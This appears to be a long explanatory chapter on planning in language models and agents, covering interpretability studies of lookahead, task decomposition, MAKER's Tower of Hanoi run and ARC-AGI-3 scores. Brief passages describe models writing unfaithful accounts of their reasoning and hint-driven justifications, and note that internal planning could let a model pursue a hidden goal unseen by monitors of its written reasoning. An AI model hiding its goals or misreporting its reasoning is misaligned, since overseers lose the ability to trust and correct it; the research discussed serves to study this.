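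In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes of the models' hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only how common each type was. But compared with similar classifiers trained on the text alone, the probes had a clear advantage only for the next event. Much of the longer-range signal may come from clues in the story so far, such as an unresolved quarrel, rather than from a plan.

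To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They suppress part of a hidden state, replace it with one from another run (activation patching) or add a chosen direction to it (steering), and see whether the output changes as predicted. Jung and colleagues steered one model, OLMo, towards and away from events that change relationships. At one strength, steering towards such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The same procedure did not control Gemma in this way, although Gemma's hidden states had been the easiest to read.

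### The rhyming study

The best-known evidence of internal planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

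The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", each usually active for one recognisable concept. They traced the word "rabbit" back through the copy to the features that contributed to it. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit".

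The copy provided only a possible explanation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", it became likely to end the line with "green", which does not rhyme. The same change at any other position had no effect. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

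The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". With "rabbit" suppressed, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because the middle of the line would not depend on the rhyme word if the model chose that word only at the end.

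The study shows that such planning can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their copy of the model lacked features for the planned words. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

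### Do other models do the same?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a test with two criteria. A feature must promote a particular later token, and suppressing the feature must remove that token and also change the next token and at least one in between. They gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised a good rhyme.

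The same model sometimes planned on programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which in Python requires the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for that later "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model improvised in other predictions, even within the same task.

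Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if the planned word also shapes the text before it. In their easiest test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the coming noun.

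Couplets gave a weaker result. In the larger models, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the second, but the earlier words in the new second line fit the new rhyme no better than those in the original had. The largest model usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme and retrieved the sound from the first line near the end.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) went further in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning "universal" after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered Gemma 2 9B from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again. It produced the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as it produced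 the old rhyme from unsteered ones, which suggests that the middle of the line had been leading up to the rhyme.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. In most of Maar and colleagues' models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing the hidden state there is much like changing the word the model has read, so it would also affect a model that just looks back for the sound when it produces the rhyme. The line break contains no rhyming word, so a change there should work only if the model has already moved information about the rhyme forward.

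In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 open models. They replaced the hidden states at each position with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the output switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
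| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Probes had found rhyme information there in the largest model of every family, so probing alone would have suggested that all of them stored a plan at that point. Size isn't sufficient, since the 70-billion-parameter model didn't rely on the line break but the 27-billion-parameter one did. The test used only five pairs of prompts, though the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B adapts the words in between.

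The results for Qwen-3 still conflict. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features they had identified as rhyme sounds, while Maar and colleagues changed everything that differed on average between two sets of lines, possibly including their subject matter. This difference might explain why only Maar and colleagues saw the middle of the line adapt, but neither team tested that explanation.

### How far ahead does the information reach?

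How far ahead models seem to plan depends on the task. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. They did much better in couplets, where the rhyme was also eight tokens away on average. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's early hidden states share with its later ones. The shared information was concentrated near the next token in an artificial grammar but extended further ahead in path-finding problems. The hidden states also contained information about correct paths that the model did not take. This may be because the model weighs alternatives, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the information could also come from a general representation of the map, or from the decoder having learned to work out the paths itself.

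Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models as they wrote out their reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Just before a model counted the last digit, a probe predicted its final answer with about 51 per cent accuracy, roughly chance. Just after, the probe's accuracy reached 97 per cent in a model the researchers had trained on such tasks by reinforcement learning, and 94 per cent in Qwen3-32B. The researchers conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon.

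This is good evidence that the models do not work out the answer first and then write the reasoning for show, at least on tasks like this. It is weaker evidence against planning, because a person can plan to count the digits without knowing the answer in advance. The researchers also tried to predict the length of the reasoning, which comes closer to testing for a plan, but mostly could not. They succeeded on the counting task, but there the length of the reasoning just follows the length of the input.

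### A network that searches

A clearer case of learned planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call the network a planner only if it represents future actions, evaluates and improves them, and acts on the result. Using probes on the hidden state, they could predict which way a box would later leave each square, and these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

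Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans. Part of its hidden state is a set of number grids laid over the board. In one grid, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will move right. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route take over. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other grids. In 88 per cent of trials, editing the routes made the network switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

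*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found similar look-ahead in the chess network Leela, which represents moves up to the seventh in a sequence. This seems to be near the network's limit. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

These networks show that training can produce real search without anyone programming it, but not that language models search in the same way. The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input, the rules never change, and each square has its own place in the hidden state. An agent repairing the shop's login has no such map. Language models are also trained differently. In basic training, a language model always continues from the correct text, even if it has just predicted the wrong word, so failing to prepare for a later word carries little penalty.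 Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may create more pressure to plan. That is plausible for agents but still a hypothesis, and Xu and colleagues' model showed a short planning horizon despite such training.

### From a line of verse to a day's work

Evidence that a small model plans a line of verse doesn't support the conclusion that a much larger one plans a day's work internally. A rhyme is about eight tokens away, while a long repair can take over a million. The mechanisms also seem to be specific to each task. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, and Maar and colleagues found different ones for rhyming and for answering questions, so there may be no general planning ability that grows with model size.

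The two problems also differ in kind, because the first line determines the sound the model needs, while the agent in the shop has to find out what is wrong and revise its plan as it goes. None of these experiments tests whether a model can do that.

An agent with a short internal planning horizon can still plan hours ahead, because it can write its plan down. None of the studies examined the internals of the largest models of 2026, which may plan further ahead internally. Hanna and Ameisen want researchers to keep measuring how far ahead models plan internally, because a model that could plan without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning.

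### What does a written plan add?

A model can store intermediate results by writing them down. On the digit-counting task, Xu and colleagues' models did little better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could write out the count. Each written total became part of the input for the next step. A written plan can likewise preserve an agent's intentions over hundreds of actions, as long as the harness keeps it in the prompt. A developer can also read the plan and object before the agent edits anything.

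But a model's written account of its reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the result. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Reasoning written before an answer can mislead too. Maar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which hints pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hints.

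Another question is whether an agent's actions match its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a way to score this from the agent's trajectory. A grader splits the plan into steps and looks for evidence that the agent completed each one, ignoring whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. If the agent openly revises its plan, the grader uses the new version. Suppose the agent in the shop plans to correct the password check but repairs the address lookup instead, without revising the plan. The agent would score poorly on the password step even though customers could log in again.

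A perfect score would not show that the plan guided the agent. Most coding agents search, edit and test in roughly that order anyway, so a plan listing those steps would match the trajectory even if it had no influence. As with hidden states, researchers can test for influence by changing the plan and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) did this in *From Plan to Action* with plans that they supplied, comparing eight variations across 21,120 trajectories from four models on software repairs. A standard plan raised the success rate, and periodic reminders reduced violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so the plans evidently had some influence. Without a plan, agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. However, an agent may treat its own plan differently from one it is given. Someone could test that by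 editing the agent's plan before it starts work, for instance by removing the step that reproduces the login fault, and checking whether the agent reproduces the fault anyway.

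## How does an agent break a long task into parts?

A written plan rarely lists every action. The agent in the shop might write "find the cause, repair it, check the other pages", and each part could take dozens of commands. Dividing the work this way keeps the plan short and can greatly reduce the number of possibilities the agent has to consider.

### Why dividing a task helps

Suppose a task takes twelve steps, with three possible actions at each. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences, and in the worst case an agent has to try them all. If the task divides into three independent parts of four steps, each part has 3⁴ = 81 sequences. The agent can solve the parts one at a time, so it tries at most 3 × 81 = 243 sequences. In general, with b choices at each of n steps, dividing the task into independent parts of m steps cuts the worst case from bⁿ sequences to (n/m) × bᵐ.

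The agent gets this saving only if it can tell when it has finished a part. If it could check only the result of all twelve steps, it would again have to search half a million combinations. The saving also depends on solving one part without undoing another.

The three-block problem from earlier, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C, shows how this can fail. The obvious division, with one part for each half of the goal, can make the agent undo its own work. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with B on C, the quickest way is to place B there while C is still on A, and then it has to remove both blocks to reach A. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. A better division begins by putting every block on the table, after which the agent can stack B on C and then A on B without undoing anything.

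The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose one part of the repair makes the login page convert addresses to lowercase, and another makes the sign-up page keep the capitals that customers type. Either change alone would let new customers log in, but both together would recreate the fault.

### Hierarchical planning, options and sound abstractions

Planning researchers worked on dividing tasks long before language models existed. In hierarchical task network planning, a designer writes methods that break a large task into smaller ones, down to actions the agent can perform directly. A method for attending a conference might be to book a flight, book a room and travel there. The planner searches only among the combinations that the methods allow.

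Reinforcement learning has a similar idea called options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a reusable multi-step action. It specifies the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing each step, and a condition for stopping. A robot with an option for opening doors can treat "open the door" as one choice, even though it takes many movements.

High-level steps are useful only if the agent can carry them out. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, give the example of editing a file in an online editor. In the detailed version, the agent enters a user name, enters a password, opens the file and changes its content. The high-level version has two actions, "log in" and "edit file". A refinement mapping specifies which detailed actions carry out each high-level action and which detailed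 conditions correspond to each high-level fact.

An abstraction is *sound* if every high-level plan in it can be turned into a working detailed plan. In the editor example, the high-level version includes whether the user has permission to edit the file. Without this information, a planner could propose "log in, edit file" for someone who lacks permission, and no sequence of detailed actions would carry out that plan.

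*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) also defines a weaker property, approximate soundness, which holds only for a finite set of problems. Testing an abstraction on examples can show at most that it is approximately sound for those examples.

### Can a language model write the abstraction?

In October 2025, Banihashemi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could write abstractions like the one for the editor. They gave it a detailed PDDL domain, one problem in that domain, a short description in English and the purpose of the abstraction, and asked it to write a simpler domain and problem that suited the purpose. They wrote 35 new examples with at most 12 actions each, and ran each one five times.

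Human experts compared the results with sample solutions, because a domain can have several good abstractions and a program would fail to match them. The experts scored how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o made and how much it correctly left alone. The table gives the average scores for each kind of example.

| Kind of abstraction | Example | Necessary changes made | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
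| Dropping a detail | Hotel bookings no longer mention the view | over 99% | over 99% |
| Merging alternatives | Booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes "book accommodation" | 97% | 96% |
| Merging a sequence | Entering a user name and password becomes "log in" | 80% | 91% |
| Merging alternative sequences | Two ways of preparing and giving a workshop become one action | 61% | 97% |

GPT-4o was given one worked example for every kind except the first, where instructions alone were enough. Merging sequences is closest to what an agent does when it divides a task. In this kind, GPT-4o mostly merged the actions correctly, and Fast Downward could find a high-level plan. GPT-4o's usual mistake was failing to combine several detailed facts into one, such as "logged in". These combined facts matter because each part of a plan depends on the state the previous part leaves. In the hardest group, GPT-4o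 also kept writing "or" into its domains even though the instructions ruled it out, and its explanation sometimes did not match what it had written.

GPT-4o could also choose parts of the wrong size. In one domain, a robot goes to a restaurant, collects an order, goes to the client's home and hands the order over. The experts expected two actions, "pick up" and "deliver", but GPT-4o sometimes merged all four steps into one. Naming the two stages in the description and the purpose fixed this, but then a person has chosen the parts and the model only has to write them in PDDL. The purpose for the online editor had also named "logging in and editing a file".

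The study also does not establish whether GPT-4o's abstractions are sound, because the researchers neither asked it for a refinement mapping nor formally verified the abstractions. VAL and Fast Downward can show that a high-level problem is well formed and has a solution, but that solution may be impossible to carry out at the detailed level.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) tests abstractions by having an agent use them. The agent, TheoryCoder-2, plays simple grid games. GPT-4o writes high-level actions in PDDL, such as "pick up" and "unlock", and a Python program that predicts the effect of each move. The planner Fast Downward makes a plan from the high-level actions, and a second search finds the moves that carry out each action. GPT-4o also writes Python functions that check whether those moves achieve the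 intended effect.

The main benefit came from reuse. In the BabyAI games, TheoryCoder-2 used about 42,000 tokens to learn "pick up" and "unlock" on two easy levels. It then needed only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens for each of three harder levels that combined them. When it had to start afresh on every level, it used about 45,000 tokens on each of the harder ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, choosing its moves directly, used between 30,000 and 50,000. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three harder levels. No system solved the remaining one, and no rival system solved both of the others.

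An abstraction may not save tokens if the agent uses it only once. On the Sokoban level, TheoryCoder-2 used 7,171 tokens even though it reused an action from an earlier game, while o4-mini used 2,608. Over all 13 tasks, however, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens with reuse and 268,000 without it, compared with 157,000 for o4-mini.

GPT-4o chose the high-level actions with a good deal of help from the designers. They arranged the levels from easy to hard, so that GPT-4o met "pick up" and "unlock" separately before it had to combine them. Their prompt also included toy examples, such as an action "eat" that changes "not eaten" to "eaten", to show how detailed an action should be. Ahmed and colleagues write that current language models find this hard to judge without help. The results also depended on how the game described its world. When BabyAI labelled doors "open_door" and "closed_door",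 GPT-4o wrote faulty checks, such as one that assumed an open door would disappear from the list of objects. It wrote correct checks once the researchers described each door as a single object that could be closed or locked.

### How large should a part be?

In a June 2025 essay on Interconnects, Lambert warned against parts that are too large or too small. He suggested, as a rough estimate, that models would have to divide work lasting several days into subproblems that each take a minute or two of computation, or 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At the time, he considered abstraction a minor problem because agents' tasks were still fairly short. The right size also depends on the model, since one model may easily complete a part that another can't.

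An agent that splits a task into smaller parts has to carry results between them more often, so context management matters more. Lambert notes that an agent with a good summary of its work can skip a finished part that it returns to by accident, or try something else after an approach has failed.

In the shop, a useful note might read "login page repaired and tested, reset page still to do, age of account ruled out". If the note leaves out the last item, then once the harness has condensed the agent's history, the agent may open another new account and repeat the test. A wrong note is worse than an incomplete one. If the agent records the login page as tested when it only edited the code, it has no reason to check the page, and it may copy a faulty repair to the reset page.

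Short notes have an advantage over a full history, even when the history would fit in the context window. Models become less reliable as the text they read gets longer, and giving a model a small part of the task with a short note leaves out most of the text that could cause errors. Partly for this reason, one experiment made the parts as small as possible.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for every move. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, it completed the puzzle without a mistake. The reasoning models in "The Illusion of Thinking" had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

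Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software passes to the next call. The position and the previous move are a perfect summary, since nothing else about the earlier moves matters. An agent repairing the shop's program can't write such a summary, because it can't predict which of its findings will matter later.

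Division alone would not have been enough, because even one wrong move in a thousand would almost certainly spoil a solution of a million moves. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

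With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 99.9 per cent. With k = 2, it would be about 35 per cent. The researchers used k = 3. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they had found such answers were more often wrong.

Their analysis also gives a reason for making each part a single move. If the task has s steps and each part has m of them, the expected cost is roughly proportional to

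s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)).

Two answers to a part count as the same vote only if they agree on every step, which becomes rare as the number of steps, m, grows. At p = 0.999, dividing by pᵐ⁻¹ multiplies the cost by about 2.7 for parts of 1,000 steps and about 22,000 for parts of 10,000 steps.

This is a strong argument for small parts when a vote requires exact agreement, but it applies less to other work. Two correct repairs to a login page can differ in every line and still pass the same test. The formula also uses the same cost per step however the designer groups the steps, so it leaves out the saving from stating the rules once for many moves.

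Voting works only if the model's mistakes differ from one sample to the next. One move took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. In the wrong answers the researchers print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. If most samples had contained that mistake, more votes would have confirmed it.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the size of the parts. They prompted the model to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. These rules leave nothing to decide, so a short program could do the same job. The researchers distinguish insight, which includes finding a strategy, from execution, and they set out to test only execution. They note that models asked for a strategy most often suggest this one. The experiment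 is good evidence that voting can make an unreliable model reliable once someone has found the right division, but it provides no evidence that an agent could find that division for a new task.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing that. GPT-4.1 mini multiplied large numbers by splitting each problem into two simpler ones. Some calls to the model proposed splits, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95 per cent of the time. The model chose the splits, but the designers required two parts each time and limited the number of levels of splitting. Multiplication is also easy to break into parts, since the standard methods children learn already do so.

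### Training models to divide problems

Researchers have also tried to train models to break down tasks. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write short hints about a mathematics problem, which they call "reasoning abstractions", and another to solve the problem using the hints. A hint may be a useful technique, an intermediate result or a warning about a common mistake, so it's broader than a list of subtasks. The first model's reward is the second model's success rate. The first model could raise that rate most easily by giving away the answer, so another language model checks that the hints don't contain it.

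Both models had to learn their roles. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. DAPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model without hints.

| Training | Without hints | With hints, average of four |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| DAPO | 37.9% | 34.9% |
| RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% |

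In the fairest comparison, RLAD with hints scored 4.5 percentage points higher than DAPO without them. The gains on two other sets of problems were about 3 and 2 points. The paper's introduction claims an average improvement of 44 per cent over DAPO on AIME, but RLAD's score of 42.5 is only about 12 per cent higher than DAPO's 37.9. The improvement is close to 44 per cent only if one compares RLAD's best hint out of four with the original model, and nobody solving a new problem would know in advance which hint was best.

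Writing hints takes extra computation, so the researchers also compared the two methods at 256 solutions per problem. RLAD, with 16 solutions for each of 16 hints, found at least one correct solution to 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 65 per cent for DAPO without hints. Repeated attempts without hints tended to resemble each other, and using different hints evidently led the model to vary its approach.

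No person wrote the hints. The researchers first had o4-mini summarise many attempted solutions, and trained the small model to imitate the summaries that helped. The small model's hints raised o4-mini's own accuracy from 80.4 to 85.8 per cent, one of the more striking results, but it is complicated by the fact that the small model had initially learned to write hints from o4-mini.

*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) more directly trains a model to break problems into parts. The model writes a list of subproblems, solves them in order and then answers the original question. During training, it writes four different lists for each problem and tries eight solutions with each. A solution earns a reward if the final answer is correct. A list earns a reward if any of its eight solutions is correct, or if none of the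 four lists leads to a correct answer. Lists with too few subproblems or in the wrong format earn nothing. Nobody has to supply correct answers to the subproblems.

Without this training, the models scored lower when they divided problems into parts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.6 per cent on four sets of competition problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 0.4 per cent when it had to write subproblems first. The stronger Qwen3-4B fell from 42.7 to 40.2 per cent. Existing models had learned to reason in one continuous sequence, and a prompt asking for subproblems kept them from using the method they were good at.

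After training to divide problems into subproblems, Qwen3-4B scored 46.1 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for a control that received similar training in ordinary reasoning. Liang and colleagues emphasise this 8.6-point difference, but 5.2 points of it arose because the control became worse than the original model. In a longer experiment with equal numbers of training attempts, the model using subproblems scored 51.3 per cent and the control 49.9 per cent. The gap was larger when the models had 32 attempts at each problem. The model using subproblems then solved 81.6 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 76.9 per cent for ordinary reasoning. As with RLAD, much of the benefit seems to come from variety between attempts.

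It is less clear that the models benefit from solving the parts one by one. When Liang and colleagues rewarded only solutions that explicitly worked through each subproblem, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 45.2 per cent. Without that requirement, the model did so in 43 per cent of its solutions. In the rest, it may have solved the subproblems without labelling them, or used the list mainly as a source of ideas, much like RLAD's hints.

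In both methods, the list or hint is complete before the model starts on the solution. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) instead describes a model that alternates between writing a short description of the next step and working out its details. This is closer to how an agent has to work, because the model can adapt later steps to what it finds in earlier ones.

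The models in both RLAD and the divide-and-conquer study tended to stop dividing problems when they could. Liang and colleagues had to require at least three subproblems, because otherwise the model soon stopped producing useful ones and went back to answering directly. When Qu and colleagues trained a single model both to write hints and to use them, it quickly stopped writing them. Rewarding correct answers was evidently not enough to keep the models doing this, at least in models with a few billion parameters working on mathematics. Lambert had predicted something similar in his essay. He did not expect models to learn planning just from training on hard tasks with many steps, and thought that laboratories would first have to show them examples of good plans, including how to divide a problem.

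## Can an agent work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation?

MAKER's designers gave it the rules of the Tower of Hanoi and a strategy, but the agent in the shop gets neither. It has to work out from six failed logins that capital letters cause the fault before it can plan a repair. The best-known tests of this kind of inference come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop.

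### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Skill at any one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or program it in by hand. A program that plays Go brilliantly after millions of practice games may be less intelligent in this sense than a person who plays tolerably after an afternoon. A fair comparison must account for what each knew beforehand and how much each practiced.

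Chollet published a set of puzzles with the definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and what symmetry looks like. Here is a small invented one in the same style, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

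```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

1 1 0 0 0        0 3 0 0 0        0 0 0 5 5
1 1 0 0 2        0 0 0 4 4        6 0 0 5 5
0 0 0 0 2        0 0 0 4 0        6 0 0 0 5

becomes          becomes          becomes

1 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 4 4            ?
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 4 0
```

In both examples, one of two shapes disappears. After the first example, the rule might be to keep the shape on the left, the shape with the lower number, or the larger shape. In the second example, the surviving shape is on the right and has the higher number, so of these rules, only "keep the larger shape" still fits. In the test grid, this rule removes the 6s and leaves the 5s.

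Language models now do very well on such puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, takes people about five minutes per puzzle, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent. It is less clear whether this reflects efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation points out in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. The model had evidently seen the format in training. It may not have seen the answers, but by Chollet's definition a high score after that much practice is less impressive.

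### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules that the player should have learned earlier.

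In these games, the agent has to decide which actions will give it useful evidence, whereas in a grid puzzle the designer has already chosen the evidence. The agent in the shop does something similar when it opens a new account to find out whether the account's age matters. The agent in these games also has to work out the goal, which the shop's developer at least hinted at.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

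S = min(1.15, h / a)².

Suppose people need 20 actions. An agent that needs 40 gets (20/40)², or 25 per cent. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number on a level, when finishing would earn it only 4 per cent. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115 per cent, although the printed formula would allow 1.15², or about 132.)

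Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes k, the score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first number stops an agent from compensating for unfinished levels by being very quick on the easy ones. An agent that finishes three levels out of five at exactly the human pace scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10 per cent. The overall score is the average across games.

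A score of 100 per cent is well above what a typical person would get. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game solvable if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, but an agent that gives up scores zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

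### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The foundation now tests models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model has no tools and carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. The table below shows scores on the "semi-private" games, which the foundation doesn't publish. The Standard scores from October on come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other scores come from the launch paper, the foundation's list of results, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

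| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

News coverage in September often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still a very large increase for two months. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent in late July and finished five public games that no model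 had completed before.

The foundation reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected that an AI able to finish the games might still need far more exploration than a person.

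Many other models still fail almost completely, including some that are good at grid puzzles. On the foundation's list, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is only slightly better on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9 per cent, but scores 72.44 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Finding a rule in prepared examples is evidently not enough to play these games well. But the list doesn't name the harness used for each score, so differences in memory between moves may account for part of the gap.

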